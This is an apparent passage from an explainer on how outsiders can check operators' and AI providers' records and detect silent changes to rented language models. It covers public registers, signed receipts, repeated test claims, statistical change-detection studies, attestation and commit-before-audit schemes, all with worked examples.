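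If a model's published compliance score rises from 95 to 98 percent over several months, the model may have improved, or the developer may have relaxed the specification. Developers should therefore publish each score with the exact versions of the model and the specification. An overseer with access to the old model and specification could test the new model against the old rules and the old model against the new ones, as with the invented agency's two thresholds.

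Chan suggests that companies that build services on top of these models should perhaps publish specifications too. For decisions about people, those specifications may matter more than the model developer's. If a language model assesses a benefits claim, the claimant needs to know what the agency told the model to look for, and she can't find that in OpenAI's or Anthropic's general principles.

### The four questions answered

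| Record | What goes into it | When | Who can see it | Could an outsider detect a backdated entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation | Versions, changes and tests | Before use, then kept current; compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities and notified bodies | No, unless one of them already has a copy |
| Terms under the Digital Services Act | Moderation rules and main ranking factors; users must hear of significant changes | No fixed deadline for notice | Everyone | Often, from the Commission's database |
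| California's SB 53 | Changed safety framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of a material change | Everyone, except for redactions | Rarely within the 30 days; later, from saved copies |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, from 1 January 2027 | The same; incident reports go only to officials | The same |
| UK register | Description of each tool | Once a tool is in use or on public trial | Everyone | Only from saved copies |
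| Canadian impact assessments | Risks and safeguards | Before use, and when functions or scope change | Everyone | Only from saved copies |
| Dutch register | Description of each algorithm | Largely up to the agency | Everyone | Only from saved copies or downloads |
| Grok's prompts | Main system prompts | When xAI chooses | Everyone | Rewritten history, yes, from an earlier copy; late posting, no |
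| Anthropic's prompt notes | Prompts for its website and apps, without some tool instructions | When Anthropic chooses | Everyone | Only from saved copies or text extracted from the model |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Intended behaviour, with old versions | When OpenAI chooses | Everyone | Rewritten history, yes, from an earlier copy; the date a model adopted it, no |
| Anthropic's constitution | Intended values and behaviour | When Anthropic chooses | Everyone | Only from saved copies |
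| X's ranking code | Parts of the code, without the live system's weights | When X chooses | Everyone | Rewritten history, yes, from an earlier copy; the date X began using it, no |

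## Checking the record from outside

Someone outside the organisation has to compare the operator's records with one another and with what the operator does. An overseer or journalist can do much of this without seeing the policy.

### Comparing receipts with the log

Suppose a journalist collects receipts from 300 people who claimed benefits from the invented agency around the time it lowered its threshold. She could check them as follows:

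1. Use the inclusion proofs to confirm that every receipt is in the public log, and save a dated copy of the log's signed root.
2. Sort the receipts by the date the agency received each claim. Those for claims received before 1 April should list policy number 7 and its commitment, 9f2c…41be. Later ones should list number 8 and 5d71…e09a.
3. Check that each policy's timestamp is earlier than the first claim it covers, that no policy number is missing, and that the agency logged a change record before number 8 took effect.
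4. Ask the agency to explain any mismatch. If its answer doesn't settle the matter, ask the overseer to demand an opening.

One receipt might be for a claim received on 20 March but list policy number 8. The agency's software may have used the date of scoring instead of the date of receipt, or an official may have held the claim back to apply the lower threshold. The journalist can't tell which. The overseer can have the agency open both policies and the claimant's file, then rerun the claim under each policy. If the claim scored 0.67, the wrong policy caused an investigation. If it scored 0.40, the mistake made no difference to this claimant, but it may have affected others.

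People who feel badly treated are more likely to volunteer their receipts, so the journalist can't use the 300 to estimate how often the agency applies the wrong policy. But the agency signed each receipt, so even one with the wrong commitment shows that something went wrong.

### Repeating the same test cases

An overseer can also look for unrecorded changes by submitting the same invented claims every month. The agency's model should give each claim the same result until the policy changes, so one different result justifies asking for an opening.

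The overseer should write test claims that score just above and just below the threshold, because a set of ordinary claims may not reveal a small change. If the agency secretly lowered its threshold from 0.70 to 0.65, only claims scoring between those two values would get a different result, and only 700 of the year's 40,000 claims score in that range. A set of 100 ordinary claims has a 17 percent chance of including none of them.

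The agency might recognise the test claims and handle them correctly while treating real claimants differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a paper on language models, recommends test prompts that a provider can't distinguish from ordinary traffic. The overseer could likewise send its claims through the normal application form and vary details that the policy ignores, such as names. Submitting a false benefit claim is normally a crime, so the overseer would need legal authority, and journalists should leave this kind of test to the overseer.

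### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Language models are harder to test in this way because their answers can vary even when nobody has changed anything. Much of the interest in the problem began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent on 1,000 questions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step.

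The first version of the study used only 500 numbers, all prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and reported the results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence that the model had lost an ability. They also objected that the study counted code as a failure if the model added any other text, without checking whether the code was correct.

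Chen and colleagues included 500 composite numbers in the revised study and still found a large fall in accuracy. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas the revised study drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, so a model can get many of them right from the last digit alone.

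James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. OpenAI had labelled and dated both versions, so the study didn't uncover a secret change, but users had little information about what had changed between them. Simon Willison wrote in a July 2023 post that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

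### Comparing answers at two dates

An overseer can check whether a model has changed without marking its answers right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The overseer collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the service, then tests whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date.

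Suppose an agency rents a language model that reads a claim and recommends one of three actions. An overseer submits the same claim 100 times in January and 100 times in March.

| | Investigate | Ask for documents | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| March | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected in each month if nothing changed | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The expected numbers are the averages of the two months. A standard measure of the difference is the chi-squared statistic,

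χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*,

where *O* is an observed number, *E* is the expected one, and the sum covers all six observed numbers. Here it comes to 8.76. If the model hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 1.3 percent of the time.

Whether that is enough to raise an alarm depends on how often the overseer runs the test. An overseer who tests monthly and raises an alarm at anything below 5 percent has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cut-off of 0.1 percent reduces that chance to about 1.2 percent, but the difference in the table, at 1.3 percent, would no longer raise an alarm. The overseer can make up for this by collecting more answers, since 200 a month in the same proportions would lower the 1.3 percent to about 0.02 percent.

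The overseer should collect each sample quickly. *You've Changed* (2025) points out that a provider may change a model before the sample is complete, and the sample would then mix answers from two versions.

### What the tests have found

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a test of this kind for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by secretly supplying a cheaper model. The test uses five prompts, each a request to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different items most often. It sends each prompt 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. It combines the five results so that one very revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

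The team tried the test on 16 models, substituting each for every other one, which gave 240 combinations. They examined four of the advertised models more closely, and the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time for each. A check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, plus up to 96 cents to collect the stored answers. Each success rate averages the results for 15 substitutes and one honest service, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 percent. For some models, minor changes to the settings also triggered an alarm, even though the model was the same.

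A test can avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm, so reports should include missed detections as well as false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test with a 10 percent limit on false alarms. In four sets of trials, the highest false-alarm rate for any honest service ranged from 0.2 to 6.9 percent.

These were controlled experiments. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in commercial services by monitoring 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. They compared each day's average probabilities with the previous day's, and counted a change only if the difference was large and far outside that endpoint's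 usual variation.

The study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows how many changes took place, so the study can't give a false-alarm rate for these services. Some of the changes may also have been trivial. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

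Only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Even when the model is set to choose the most probable token, such a prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can widen the difference in probability enough that only one of them appears.

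The team tried the method on nine small models that they had deliberately altered. The test scored a randomly chosen altered model above a randomly chosen unaltered one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the next-best text-only method at the same cost. They then sampled 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public change log from the provider Together AI confirmed one of them and explained it, which the test alone could not do. On 29 January, Together AI had begun sending requests for one model from the French company Mistral to an entirely different model.

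Tests like these can miss changes that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model. At that rate, there would have been a 59 percent chance that none of three test requests was affected.

### Why outside tests can't identify the cause

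Suppose a rented model used to recommend investigating a certain claim in 20 percent of runs and now does so in 30 percent. The provider may have installed a different model, or it may have kept the old one and added a final step that multiplies the probability of "investigate" by 1.5 and the probability of "don't investigate" by 0.875. Both systems would recommend an investigation 30 percent of the time, so an overseer couldn't tell them apart no matter how many times they resubmitted the claim.

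Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that this ambiguity is general. If the original model gives every answer in a pattern some chance of appearing, a provider can find an adjustment that makes the original model produce that pattern. Hidden instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings can also produce changes that look alike from outside. An overseer who detects a change therefore generally can't tell which component caused it without further access.

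The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that large providers secretly adjust answers in this way. The ambiguity also shrinks when outsiders have access to more than the model's answers. For example, if the model's weights are public, an overseer can run the model independently and compare its behavior with the service's.

Camargo proposes that providers make the cause visible by combining attestation with change logging:

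- The provider runs the important parts of the system on secure hardware.
- The attestation includes hashes of the model and of the rules for adjusting, sampling and filtering its answers.
- The provider signs every change to those rules and enters it in a tamper-evident log.
- Independent auditors check that the attested system matches the policy the provider has declared.

The signed statement would have the form

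*R* = Sign(*H*(*θ*), *H*(*I*), *H*(*S*), *H*(*C*), *t*),

where *H* is a hash function, *θ* is the model's weights, *I* is the rules for adjusting answers, *S* is the sampling settings, *C* is the program that runs the model, and *t* is the time. An overseer could compare the statements from January and March. If only *H*(*I*) had changed, the provider had kept the model and altered the adjustment.

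This formula has no separate entries for system prompts or retrieved documents. Camargo includes both in a longer manifest suggested for future standards, which is preferable. If xAI's account of the July 2025 Grok incident is right, the cause was hidden text that a hash of the model's weights would not have covered. Even a complete attestation shows only that the declared system ran, not that its rules are fair or lawful.

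### Committing before the auditor draws the data

The order of events also matters when an auditor tests whether a model is accurate enough to use. Luck and colleagues, whose engineered model passed its audit and did badly on fresh data, reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating. Their remedy has three steps:

1. The provider commits to its finished model.
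2. The auditor draws a random set of test cases, independently of the model and its training data, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the required standard on those cases.

The provider can't adapt the model to the test because it has to commit before the auditor chooses the cases. The auditor still needs a large enough sample. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is *t*. The auditor passes the model if its error rate in the sample is no more than *t* + *δ*, where *δ* is a margin for chance. With *n* test cases, the probability of failing a model whose true error rate is within *t*, or of passing one whose true rate is above *t* + 2*δ*, is at most

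2e^(−2*nδ*²).

The chance that the error rate in the sample differs from the model's true error rate by more than the margin is below 0.1 percent with 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, or with 40,000 cases and a margin of one point. With a limit of 10 percent and 10,000 cases, the auditor would pass a model with errors in up to 12 percent of the sample. A model with a true error rate above 14 percent would almost certainly fail, and one with a rate between 10 and 14 percent might pass or fail.

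The invented agency would have difficulty collecting samples of this size. Inspectors have to investigate a claim to learn the right answer, and 10,000 investigations is more than eight times the number of claims the agency flagged in a year at its old threshold. With 1,000 test claims, the same reliability would require a margin of about 6.3 points, so the auditor could confidently rule out only error rates above about 23 percent.

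The auditor also can't reuse test claims the agency has already seen. If the agency retrains its model, it has to make a new commitment, and the auditor then has to draw new claims. The sample should come from the kind of claims the model will score in practice, because the result is weak evidence about any others.

### Who can do the checking

| Who | What they can check | What they need |
|---|---|---|
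| Claimant or adviser | Whether a receipt is valid and its facts are right | The receipt and the public log |
| Journalist or campaign group | Whether receipts, policy versions and change records agree | Receipts from many people and saved copies of the log |
| Researcher | Whether a model's answers have changed | An account with the provider and a small budget |
| Regulator or auditor | Whether the policy produced the recorded outcomes, and which part of it changed | Openings, case files, attestations and the legal power to demand them |
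| Court | Whether one disputed decision followed the policy and the law | The openings and file for that case |

How much an outsider can check depends heavily on their legal power. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes they suspected. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, although Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. A regulator could have ordered the companies to produce their records, but the researchers had no such power.

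Undetected changes can also mislead people who never agreed to take that risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of AI model access, found frequent failures and deceptive claims about which model the customer was getting. A researcher who tests a model's safety through such a reseller may publish results that don't hold for the official model.

If nobody does these checks, an operator can apply the wrong policy for years while publishing commitments that look correct. The journals examined by the COMPare project similarly printed papers that departed from their registered plans. Saved receipts and log entries would still let someone investigate later, but by then some claimants would have missed their deadline to appeal.

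Volunteers can't be relied on to do this checking, even when the cost is small. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five language models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A law that requires operators to publish commitments should therefore also name a body to check them, fund its work, and require it to publish its findings at least once a year.
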